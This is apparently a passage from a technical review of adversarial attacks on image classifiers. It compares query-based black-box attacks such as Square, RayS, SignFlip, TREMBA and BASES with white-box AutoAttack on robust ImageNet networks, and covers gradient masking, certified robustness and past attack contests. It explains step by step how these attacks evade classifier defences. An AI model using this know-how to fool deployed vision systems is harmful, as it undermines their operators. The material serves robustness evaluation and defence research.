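RobustBlack gives two different settings for Square's 79% success rate, and these results also help to show which is right. In one place, Djilani and colleagues say that the rate falls from 79.04% on the standard ResNet-50 to 16.06% on the robust one, and the 16.06% matches their result for the robust network at 4/255 and 1,000 queries. In another, they give 79% for a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues had succeeded on every image against a standard ResNet-50 at 12.75/255, needing at most 11 queries for half of them. A rate of only 79% at a larger budget would be implausible, so the 79.04% very probably belongs to 4/255 and 1,000 queries.

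### Attacks that see only the label

Label-only attacks look for the nearest point on the decision boundary, where even a small change can alter the label. For a direction d, the distance to the boundary is

$$g(d)=\min\{\,r>0 : f(x+r\,d/\|d\|_2)\neq y\,\}.$$

Choosing the direction is harder than finding such a distance, which binary search can do with few queries. If the label is correct 4 levels away from the original image and wrong 12 levels away, the attacker tries 8, then 6 or 10, and so on.

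HopSkipJump (2019) chooses the direction of each step by estimating a gradient from labels. It starts with a misclassified image and uses a binary search between that image and the original to find a point on the boundary. From there, it makes many tiny random moves and checks the label after each. Adding up the moves that give a wrong label and subtracting those that give the correct one yields an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack steps in that direction, into the misclassified region, and then moves back towards the original image by another binary search. The procedure resembles NES, but the attacker learns from each query only which side of the boundary a point is on.

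In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) argued that estimating gradients from labels takes too many queries. They also noted that the earlier label-only attacks were designed for the ℓ2 norm and performed poorly under ℓ∞. Their attack searches only directions in which every input value changes by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every value going up, then reverses the change for a block of values and queries the target at the shortest distance found so far. If the label there is correct, the attack rejects the new direction after that one query. Otherwise, the boundary must be closer in the new direction, and a binary search finds the distance. The attack succeeds once the distance is within the budget.

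The quick check saves many queries, but it can reject a good direction. If a ray enters and leaves a small misclassified region before the tested distance, the model classifies the point at that distance correctly even though an adversarial example lies closer.

Chen and Gu proved that the basic version of RayS, which reverses one value at a time, ends at a direction that no single reversal can improve, given enough queries. For an ImageNet input, one pass through all the values takes at least 150,528 queries. RayS makes much faster progress by reversing blocks of values, starting with the whole image as one block, then using two blocks, four, eight and so on. However, 1,000 queries are not quite enough to finish the round with 512 blocks, each containing 294 values, so a label-only attack with that limit can make only fairly coarse changes.

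SignFlip, the label-only attack in RobustBlack, also focuses on the signs of the perturbation. It starts from a misclassified image and repeatedly shrinks the perturbation a little, then reverses the signs of a few randomly chosen entries. It accepts a change only if the label stays wrong. The attack succeeds if the largest change to any value falls to 4/255 before the queries run out.

### Searching with help from surrogates

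TREMBA and BASES use surrogates to reduce the number of possibilities they have to search.

TREMBA searches a learned space with far fewer dimensions than the image. Its generator, already trained on the surrogates, compresses an image into a short code and turns that code into a perturbation. During the attack, TREMBA keeps the generator fixed and uses NES to update the code, based on the target's scores for 20 nearby codes. By the approximation above, 20 random directions give a cosine of about 0.01 for an ImageNet image, but about 0.1 in a space of 2,000 dimensions. But TREMBA can only find perturbations that its generator can produce. RobustBlack trained the generator on four standard networks, so the generator may produce few perturbations that would fool a robust network.

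BASES searches an even smaller space, with one dimension per surrogate. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, run PGD on a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

$$x^{*}(w)=\arg\min_{x'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,L_i(x'),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

Here x′ stays within the budget, and L_i is low when surrogate i gives the answer the attacker wants. All the weights start equal. If the first image fails, the attack makes two new images, one with one surrogate's weight slightly raised and the other with that same weight slightly lowered. It queries the target with both and keeps the weights that worked better. If the target resembles one of the surrogates, that surrogate's weight should gradually rise.

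Cai and colleagues report success rates above 99% for untargeted attacks on standard ImageNet networks, with an average of one or two queries per image. Most of these attacks must therefore have succeeded at or near the first attempt, before the weights had changed much. In those cases, BASES was acting as an ordinary transfer attack from several surrogates. The search matters more for targeted attacks, which needed about three queries on average and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

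In RobustBlack, BASES could hardly change the weights of its surrogate models. Djilani and colleagues used ten surrogates, each with a starting weight of 0.1, and allowed 20 updates of 0.005. If the attack takes the surrogates in turn, it updates each weight twice, so a weight can rise only to about 0.11 or fall to about 0.09. Djilani and colleagues count one query per update, but the published algorithm makes two, so BASES may have used about 40 queries per image instead of 20.

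### Success rates on robust networks

Djilani and colleagues ran these attacks on all three robust networks from 2020 and on four newer networks with more elaborate training. The success rates are for a budget of 4/255, and BASES and TREMBA used only standard surrogates:

| Target | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% | 2.36% | 50.53% |
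| ResNet-50 | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% | 2.83% | 43.84% |
| WRN-50-2 | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% | 2.35% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.34% | 1.38% | 28.01% |
| Swin-B | 8.71% | 1.28% | 1.14% | 0.96% | 27.14% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.47% | 1.16% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% | 25.98% |

On WRN-50-2, Square succeeded on about 517 of the 3,423 images that the network first classified correctly. SignFlip succeeded on about 130, TREMBA on 110 and BASES on 80. AutoAttack, with white-box access, succeeded on about 1,467, nearly three times as many as Square.

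With the same limit of 1,000 queries, Square succeeded four times as often as SignFlip on WRN-50-2. Part of the difference must come from Square's access to scores, since SignFlip sees only labels. SignFlip is also slow on undefended networks. At the same limit and budget, it succeeded on less than 40% of images against the standard ResNet-50. Its 3.79% success rate on WRN-50-2 therefore reflects the limited information in 1,000 labels as much as the network's robustness.

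The surrogates limited TREMBA and BASES. Against the standard ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of images and BASES on 81.08%. Against WRN-50-2, BASES succeeded less often than the best plain transfer attack (2.35% versus 2.78%), and TREMBA did only slightly better despite making about 4,000 queries per image. Square made a quarter as many queries as TREMBA and succeeded almost five times as often, because it can put a square anywhere in the image whether or not the change would fool another network.

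BlackboxBench would have suggested a different ranking of the attacks. Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query attacks and found that score-based attacks with surrogates, including BASES, used queries most efficiently. The best score-based attack they tested was MCG, which also uses a surrogate, and the best label-only attack was CISA. But RobustBlack paired standard surrogates with robust targets, where the surrogates helped little.

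Zheng and colleagues also found that networks such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries in the newer networks. In RobustBlack, the robust ConvNeXt and Swin networks likewise resisted Square better than the three robust networks from 2020. Djilani and colleagues attribute this to heavy data augmentation, which they say gives the target a boundary unlike the surrogate's. That can't explain the Square results, because Square uses no surrogate. A simpler explanation is that fewer images are vulnerable on the newer networks. Square's success rate was 32% to 33% of AutoAttack's on the four newer networks, 35% on WRN-50-2 and 41% on ResNet-18. From ResNet-18 to Swin-L, AutoAttack's success rate fell by about half and Square's by a little more than half.

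### Robust surrogates for the hybrid attacks

Djilani and colleagues then gave BASES and TREMBA robust surrogates, a WRN-101-2 and a Swin-B. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard surrogates and the second for the robust ones, still at 4/255:

| Target | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.08% → 17.94% | 89.56% → 67.54% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 2.36% → 11.95% | 4.06% → 10.58% |
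| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 1.16% → 12.02% | 1.47% → 4.94% |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.26% → 12.55% | 1.25% → 4.40% |

On Swin-L, BASES's success rate rose tenfold and passed Square's, although BASES used at most a few dozen queries and Square used 1,000. BASES succeeded almost half as often as AutoAttack. It also improved on ResNet-18, but Square's success rate there was still much higher, at 20.58%.

The surrogates probably account for most of this improvement. MI-FGSM, which makes no queries, reached 8.94% on Swin-L and 12.44% on ResNet-18 with only the robust WRN-101-2 as a surrogate. BASES did slightly worse on ResNet-18. It did better on Swin-L, but it also had Swin-B as a surrogate, a smaller network with a similar architecture and the same training recipe. An experiment that kept the two surrogates at equal weights would show how much the queries added.

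Djilani and colleagues didn't include WRN-50-2 in this experiment. BASES succeeded on about 12% of images against each of the three robust targets in the table, so a similar rate seems likely for WRN-50-2. That would be about five times the BASES rate with standard surrogates, but still below Square's 15.09%. An attacker could combine the two methods by starting Square from an image prepared on a robust surrogate instead of from stripes, but RobustBlack doesn't test this combination.

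### Larger perturbations

TREMBA is much more dangerous at larger perturbation budgets. Djilani and colleagues report these success rates on WRN-50-2, again with standard surrogates:

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, doubled query budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 3.22% | 9.04% | 31.77% | 36.24% |
| BASES | 2.35% | 5.27% | 12.07% | 12.23% |

At 16/255, TREMBA succeeded almost twice as often as the best transfer attack from a standard surrogate (17.27%). Even on Swin-L, it reached 16.41%, compared with 4.79% for BASES. TREMBA may do better because its generator produces large-scale patterns, and robust networks seem more sensitive to broad changes than to fine detail. However, a broad change of only 4 levels may be too faint to affect them.

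Extra queries made a negligible difference to BASES, whose weights can't change much, but they helped TREMBA. Doubling the queries gave TREMBA another 4.5 points on WRN-50-2, or about 150 images, and 4 points on Swin-L, so it was evidently still improving when its queries ran out. Djilani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that extra queries make a negligible difference.

### How much the query limit matters

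RobustBlack allowed Square far fewer queries than other tests do. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) set Square's limit in AutoAttack at 5,000 queries, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used 10,000 for their main ImageNet tests.

A lower query limit also changes the search, because Square adjusts its schedule to the limit. After 1,000 queries, a 10,000-query run has only shrunk its squares to a quarter of their original width, while a 1,000-query run has gone through every size, with a tenth as many attempts at each. Djilani and colleagues also started with squares covering 80% of the image instead of 5%. On the published schedule, the smallest squares would then be about 13 pixels wide instead of 3, too wide for the finest corrections. Neither paper compares starting sizes on a robust ImageNet network.

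Results on CIFAR-10 give some idea of what more queries can achieve. Croce and Hein report accuracy under Square alone, with 5,000 queries, and under the whole of AutoAttack. The table converts their figures for three wide residual networks into success rates. The budget is 8/255 for two of them and 0.031, which is almost the same, for the TRADES network:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Square | AutoAttack | Square's share of AutoAttack's successes |
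|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 39.1% | 49.5% | 79% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 30.0% | 37.5% | 80% |
| WRN-28-10, extra data | 89.69% | 25.7% | 33.6% | 76% |

On these networks, a black-box attacker with access to output scores and 5,000 queries could successfully attack more than three-quarters of the images that AutoAttack could. NAttack, with up to 20,000 queries, reached about 90% of AutoAttack's success rate on the network of Mądry and colleagues. Square reached only 35% of AutoAttack's success rate on WRN-50-2.

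The number of queries is only one possible reason for the difference. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so a random search has far fewer combinations to try, and the perturbation budget is twice as large. Tests on even smaller images suggest that size matters. Images of handwritten digits have only 784 input values, and Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square up to 50 times on each one, with 20,000 queries per run. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 88.25% accuracy, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack known at the time. Square reduced a TRADES digit classifier to 92.58% accuracy, lower than the 93.33% left by the best white-box attack. These tests used up to a million queries per image, so they show what is possible in principle more than what an attacker would try.

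Papers on query attacks often also report the average number of queries, but this can be misleading for robust targets. Andriushchenko and colleagues calculate it only over successful attacks, as is common, so an attack that quickly succeeds on the easiest 3% of images and fails on the rest would have a very low average. In their ℓ2 tests on standard networks, Square appeared slower than it was because it also succeeded on difficult images that its competitors missed. When they counted only the images on which all the attacks had succeeded, Square was the fastest. For robust networks, they consider the accuracy that remains after the attack more important than the number of queries.

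For WRN-50-2 at 4/255, more queries could therefore raise Square's success rate well above 15.09%, up to a limit of about 43% if AutoAttack has found nearly all the vulnerable images. Square would succeed on about a third of the images if its share of AutoAttack's successes rose to the level seen on CIFAR-10. That would probably take more than 5,000 queries, because ImageNet inputs are so much larger than CIFAR-10's. Andriushchenko and colleagues published success-against-queries curves for ImageNet, but only for standard networks, so the curves don't show how quickly the rate would rise on a robust one.

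## Why black-box resistance can mislead: bounds, masked gradients and certificates

On the robust WRN-50-2 at 4/255, the best transfer attack from a standard surrogate succeeded on 2.78% of the images the network had classified correctly, Square on 15.09% and AutoAttack on 42.87%. The network and the perturbation budget were the same each time, so the same images were vulnerable, and the attacks differed in how many of them they succeeded on.

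### Every success rate is a lower bound

Let V be the share of correctly classified images that have at least one adversarial example within the budget. No attack can succeed on an image that has none, so no success rate can exceed V. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, by submitting images to a private copy of the network. The best black-box attack therefore can't beat the best white-box attack:

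$$S_{\text{black-box}}^{\text{best}}\;\le\;S_{\text{white-box}}^{\text{best}}\;\le\;V .$$

Nobody can run the best possible attack. At 4/255, a pixel value of 120 has nine permitted settings, from 116 to 124, so an ImageNet input has up to 9^150,528 permitted versions. Real attacks try only a tiny fraction of them, so their success rates are lower bounds on V. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because a single working attack is enough to refute a defence.

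A transfer success rate of 2.78% proves only that V is at least 2.78%. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The transfer attacks on WRN-50-2 left its accuracy at 66.6% or more, far above AutoAttack's figure of 38.14%, so they cannot test that figure.

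The best white-box attack on a model is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, but a particular black-box attack can still beat a particular white-box one. In cryptography, a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Beware the Black-Box* that this doesn't always hold in tests of image classifiers, because the usual white-box attacks rely on gradients and a defence can make gradients useless.

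*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives the example of an undefended network whose output scores are rounded very finely. The rounding almost never changes the label, but it makes the scores flat between steps, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves the image. An attack that compares the scores at two points far enough apart can still estimate the slope. A white-box attacker who noticed the rounding could remove it.

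### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking is the general name for this defect. Athalye and colleagues identify three ways that a defence's design can cause it. The defence may include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. They also list five warning signs:

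| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | The multi-step attack has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | The attacker did better with less information |
| An unlimited budget gives less than 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing |
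| A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate | It permits every smaller perturbation and many more |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, mainly with two techniques. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence normally but replaces the component that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random runs.

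Logit pairing shows how easily a default test can miss the problem. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. They also tried "logit squeezing", which penalises large logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that squeezing, and pairing applied to clean images, distorted the loss surface without providing actual robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square on digit classifiers trained in these ways. The table shows the accuracy that each attack left:

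| Training method | PGD, one run | PGD, up to 10,000 restarts | SignHunter | Square, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 65.7% | 2.6% |

A single run of Square revealed a weakness that PGD needed thousands of restarts to find. But SignHunter, also a black-box attack, left accuracy almost as high as one run of PGD did. A researcher who had used SignHunter to check the PGD result would still have overestimated the model's robustness.

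### Ensemble adversarial training

Training can mask a network's gradients unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on single-step attacks can reach a low loss in two very different ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can curve so sharply around each image that the single step goes in a poor direction.

They found the second solution in an Inception v3 network that two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had helped to train on ImageNet for an earlier paper. It had been trained against Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely. With a budget of 16/256, Step-LL images computed on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while those transferred from an ordinary Inception v4 produced 36.3%. Adding a small random move before the gradient step,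 within the same total budget, raised the white-box error rate to 64.8%, because it took the image out of the distorted region.

Ensemble adversarial training addresses this by adding adversarial examples from other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues report these error rates for Inception v3, with the last column giving the worst result from a set of transfer attacks:

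| Training | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble adversarial training improved resistance to the black-box attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried, but they acknowledged that the models had almost no white-box robustness. Kannan and colleagues later measured 1.3% accuracy for ensemble adversarial training under multi-step white-box attacks, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. They used targeted attacks, which are harder for the attacker, so untargeted attacks would probably have reduced accuracy even further.

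Later attacks also lowered the black-box accuracy. Kannan and colleagues prepared transfer attacks on a network trained with multi-step adversarial training and used them to cut the ensemble-trained network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. Tramèr and colleagues' strongest network, an Inception ResNet v2, originally kept 73.0% accuracy under the worst transfer attack, but they reported in a 2020 update that the skip gradient method reduced this to 22%.

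### When Square or a transfer attack beats AutoAttack's gradient attacks

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the loss jump, and the gradient on one side of a jump does not predict the loss on the other.

The defence's developers reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that used it. They had tested it with transfer attacks from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an attack that smooths out the jumps by estimating the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations of the image. This attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

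RobustBench lists a different network with the same defence, a DenseNet-121 with 79.28% clean accuracy. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. After the gradient attacks had finished, Square lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 additional points, a clear sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues then ran Square 30 times with different random choices, counting an image as broken if any run succeeded, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. This case led them to add the warning about Square to AutoAttack.

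Transferred examples can also expose masking if the surrogate is close enough to the target. One RobustBench entry modifies an existing robust WRN-70-16 by adding a component that solves a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the original network had 66.58% accuracy and the modified network had 71.28%. When testers also used adversarial examples prepared on the original network, the modified network's accuracy fell to 64.20%, so the apparent improvement came from the difficulty of attacking the new component directly.

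### Scores close to clean accuracy

Purification defences use a generative model to clean the image before the classifier sees it. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, adjust each image so that a model trained to fill in hidden patches can reconstruct it more accurately. They then pass the result to a WRN-28-10. For the strongest version of their defence, they report these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

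| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.11% |
| Square | 93.27% |
| FAB | 93.38% |
| RayS | 93.03% |
| BPDA with EOT | 85.41% |
| AutoAttack with full gradients | 75.83% |
| PGD with EOT and exact gradients | 62.13% |

Dou and colleagues present Square, FAB and RayS as black-box attacks. Two of the three left accuracy slightly higher than it was on unattacked images. The largest increase was fewer than two of the 512 test images, so the attacks had no measurable effect. Yet PGD with exact gradients succeeded on about a third of the images that the system had classified correctly.

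Dou and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and FAB needs gradients, which likely explains the black-box scores. Dou and colleagues may therefore have prepared the attacks on the undefended classifier, in which case the scores only show that those examples stop working after purification.

If Square and RayS did query the whole system, its randomness would have interfered with them. Suppose a new square lowers the average margin by 0.01, while random variation in the purifier shifts each reading by about 0.05. If the variation is Gaussian, comparing one reading before the change with one after correctly shows a drop only about 56% of the time. Averaging 100 readings on each side raises this to 92% but takes 100 times as many queries. Label-only attacks have a similar problem, because one chance error can make a point appear to be across the decision boundary.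 Mahmood and colleagues left query attacks out of their study of nine defences on the grounds that even a little random noise may be enough to stop them.

A table like this can show that an attacker who ignores the randomness will probably fail, which has some practical value, but it can't show that adversarial examples are rare. *Keep It Real* (2025) interprets the same kind of result more cautiously. It reports that a purification defence had higher accuracy under attack than on clean inputs, and concludes that the attack had failed to produce useful gradients.

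White-box tests of purification can mislead in the same way. BPDA usually treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion purifiers, which add random noise and then remove it, substantially alter even clean images, so this approximation gives poor gradients. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) made exact gradients practical to compute by saving the image at every purification step and recomputing the steps one by one. DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% against attacks using approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai measured 45.69% with exact gradients and one purification run per image, and 42.75% with 50 runs.

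Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a system misclassifies an image in 5% of runs by chance, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% probability of seeing at least one error. Du and colleagues therefore save the attacked images and retest them over many new runs.

### Why PGD-trained wide networks pass these checks

An ordinary PGD-trained WideResNet has no rounding, randomness or inner optimisation loop to mask its gradients. Its training also makes accidental masking less likely. A single-step attack computes its gradient only at the original image, so distorting the loss there can defeat it. PGD starts at a random point and recomputes the gradient after every step, so the loss would have to be distorted in many places at once. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients in the CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues. Their attacks reduced its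 accuracy to 47%, close to the original claim.

If the gradients are useful, an attack's exact settings shouldn't matter much. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran PGD with step sizes from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget. An adversarially trained WRN-28-10 kept between 61.86% and 63.15% accuracy, and a WRN-34-20 kept between 56.82% and 57.55%. APGD, which chooses its own step sizes, lowered accuracy only to 61.47% and 56.76%.

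Results from the earlier sections fit this pattern. More PGD steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network, transferred examples did less damage than direct attacks, and success rates on an adversarially trained ResNet-34 rose to 99.46% as the budget grew. The most relevant check for WRN-50-2 compares AutoAttack with Square, and AutoAttack succeeded on far more images. With only 1,000 queries per image, though, Square might have failed to reveal moderate masking.

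The training method matters here, not the width, since RobustBench also lists a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-28-10 with other defences that score 0.26% and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Even PGD training doesn't prevent gradient masking under every kind of perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the ℓ∞-trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD with 100 restarts left it with 59.8% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left it with 16.7%.

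### Certificates bound vulnerability from the other side

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the network's answer for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It can't exceed the true robust accuracy, so the two kinds of test enclose the true value:

$$R_{\text{certified}}\;\le\;R_{\text{true}}\;\le\;R_{\text{under attack}} .$$

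The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench includes a small five-layer network trained for verification. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the last two figures, which differ by 0.4 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. The strongest possible attack would therefore overturn between 27.0% and 27.9% of its correct answers. The WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, but no useful lower bound. It is almost certainly the better classifier, with or without an attacker, but its robustness is much less well established.

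Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to get a certificate from a single pass through a network. The method needs the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the scores can change for a given change in the image. For the Euclidean norm, the certified radius is

$$r(x)=\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where z_y is the highest score. If L is 1 and the top score leads by 0.6, no perturbation shorter than about 0.42 can change the answer. The certificate only guarantees that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can have one too.

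An ordinary network has such a constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid bound that is usually far too large. If each of 50 layers could double a perturbation, the bound would be 2^50, or about 10^15, and the certified radius would be practically zero. Exact verification is also impractical for a network of this size.

Some ImageNet networks much larger than WRN-50-2 have certificates, but only those designed to provide them. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes Lipschitz-constrained networks with over a billion weights and certifies them at radii of 36/255 and 1, conventionally measured in the Euclidean norm. These guarantees are small by the standards of an ℓ∞ test. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a radius of 1 covers changing every value by only about 0.66 levels out of 255, and a radius of 36/255 covers about 0.09, compared with the usual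 budget of 4 levels for WRN-50-2.

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers and derives a certified radius from the size of the majority. A developer could apply it to WRN-50-2, but the guarantee would be probabilistic, each image would need many passes through the network, and the certificate would cover the voting system instead of the network.

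An attacker could overturn at least 42.87% of the robust WRN-50-2's correct answers at 4/255. Nobody appears to have published a certificate that rules out a much higher share. However, newer attacks have improved on AutoAttack by less than half a point on average, which suggests that the true share is close to the lower bound.

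## Contests and deployed systems

AutoAttack's 42.87% for the robust WRN-50-2 is a lower bound, and how close it is to the true value depends on the effort put into the attack. Developers who test their own defence may stop looking for weaknesses once the results seem good. In a contest, the attackers are outsiders with a reason to break the defence. Attackers of a commercial service also don't choose its design or know its training data.

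### The CIFAR-10 challenge

Mądry and colleagues presented their training method as a security guarantee that would cover any attacker, and in July 2017 they invited others to test it. The target in *cifar10 challenge* (2017) was a wide residual network with PGD training at 8/255. The organisers released its architecture and training code but kept the weights and random seed secret. They also published a cryptographic hash of the weight file so anyone could check later that they hadn't swapped the network.

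Entrants altered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels, and emailed them to the organisers, who replied with the network's accuracy and its prediction for every image. Entrants could learn a little from each reply but could not run thousands of rounds by email, so the contest in effect tested transfer attacks.

In December 2017 the organisers published the weights, closed the black-box contest and opened a white-box one. These are the network's accuracies under the attacks listed by August 2018:

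| Attack | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with CW loss, standard surrogate | 85.23% | – |
| FGSM with CW loss, robust surrogate | 67.25% | 54.92% |
| PGD with CW loss, robust surrogate | 64.38% | 47.76% |
| PGD with cross-entropy, robust surrogate | 63.39% | 47.04% |
| PGD with cross-entropy, ten restarts | – | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | – | 44.71% |

The surrogates apply only to the black-box column. The best white-box entry left 1,868 fewer images correctly classified than the best black-box entry. If the secret network's clean accuracy was about 87%, like that of the network in the organisers' paper, the success rates were roughly 49% for the white-box entry and 27% for the black-box entry.

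All four black-box entries came from the organisers, who posted them at the start as reference points. Under the rules, any valid attack that beat the list would take first place, so apparently no outsider got below 63.39% in five months. But the list doesn't show how many people tried. The organisers' best entry also used a very good surrogate, a public network they had trained with the same code. Few attackers on a deployed system would have one like it.

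The white-box list is better evidence because it includes entries from outsiders. Tianhang Zheng submitted the top two entries, which lowered the organisers' best result by 2.3 points. Restarting PGD from ten random starts accounted for 1.8 of those points. AutoAttack's later result for the group's WRN-34-10, 44.04%, is less than one point lower still.

The same group's contest for handwritten digits, *mnist challenge* (2017), did attract outside black-box entries. Florian Tramèr ran PGD against three independently trained robust copies of the network and left the target with 93.54% accuracy. AdvGAN, which trains one network to produce perturbations that fool another, left it with 92.76%. The contest format did not allow query attacks such as Square, which later cut the accuracy of the group's digit classifier to 88.25% and showed that a black-box attacker could lower it much further than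 the contest entries had.

### The 2018 competition

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) tested defences on larger images. Its organisers ran more than 20 defences against 48 attackers on a secret dataset similar to ImageNet. Attackers could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, eight times the limit used to train the usual robust WRN-50-2. A defence got credit for an image only if it correctly classified every attacker's version.

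This "all-or-nothing" rule is severe. Suppose each of the 48 attacks succeeds on 2% of the images. If they all succeed on the same images, the defence gets 98% right. If the successes are independent, it gets 38% right, and if no two attacks succeed on the same image, it gets 4% right.

The winning defence kept 50.6% accuracy and the runner-up 40.8%. All the others finished below 10%, and many below 1%. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning method. The network was an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101, not a WideResNet, with a denoising block added after every residual block. A ResNeXt is a residual network that splits the convolution in each block into parallel groups.

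Xie and colleagues had noticed that a perturbation too faint to see in the image grows as it passes through the layers, until the network responds strongly to parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. Their denoising block averages this noise away. It replaces the features x_i at each position with a weighted mean over all positions:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j .$$

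The weight f depends on the features at the two positions, and C(x) normalises the sum. Averaging can remove useful detail as well as noise, so the block passes the result through a 1 × 1 convolution and adds it back to the original features.

Most of the resistance came from adversarial training, though. Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks from the 2017 competition on ImageNet validation images, with the 2018 budget and scoring rule:

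| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training only | 43.1% |
| The same with four denoising blocks | 46.4% |
| The same with denoising after every block | 49.5% |

Some of the gain from denoising comes from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 62.32% to 65.30% with four denoising blocks. Together, the five attacks caused errors on about 31% of the images that the plain network had classified correctly, and on about 29% for the denoising network.

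The 2017 winner, which removes noise from the pixels before classification, failed mainly against two of the five attacks. Without those two, it kept 13.4%. Its first place in 2017 did not predict how it would do under a stricter rule, even against attacks from the same year's contest.

The 2018 winner was less accurate when the attacker had its weights. PGD with 100 steps reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 40.4%, even though the attack had half the contest's budget and the harder task of producing a randomly chosen class. The contest used different images, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the winner's 50.6% there, but the gap suggests that the 48 attackers missed many adversarial examples. Their surrogates are unknown. If most of them used standard networks, the RobustBlack results imply that robust surrogates would have lowered the winner's accuracy further.

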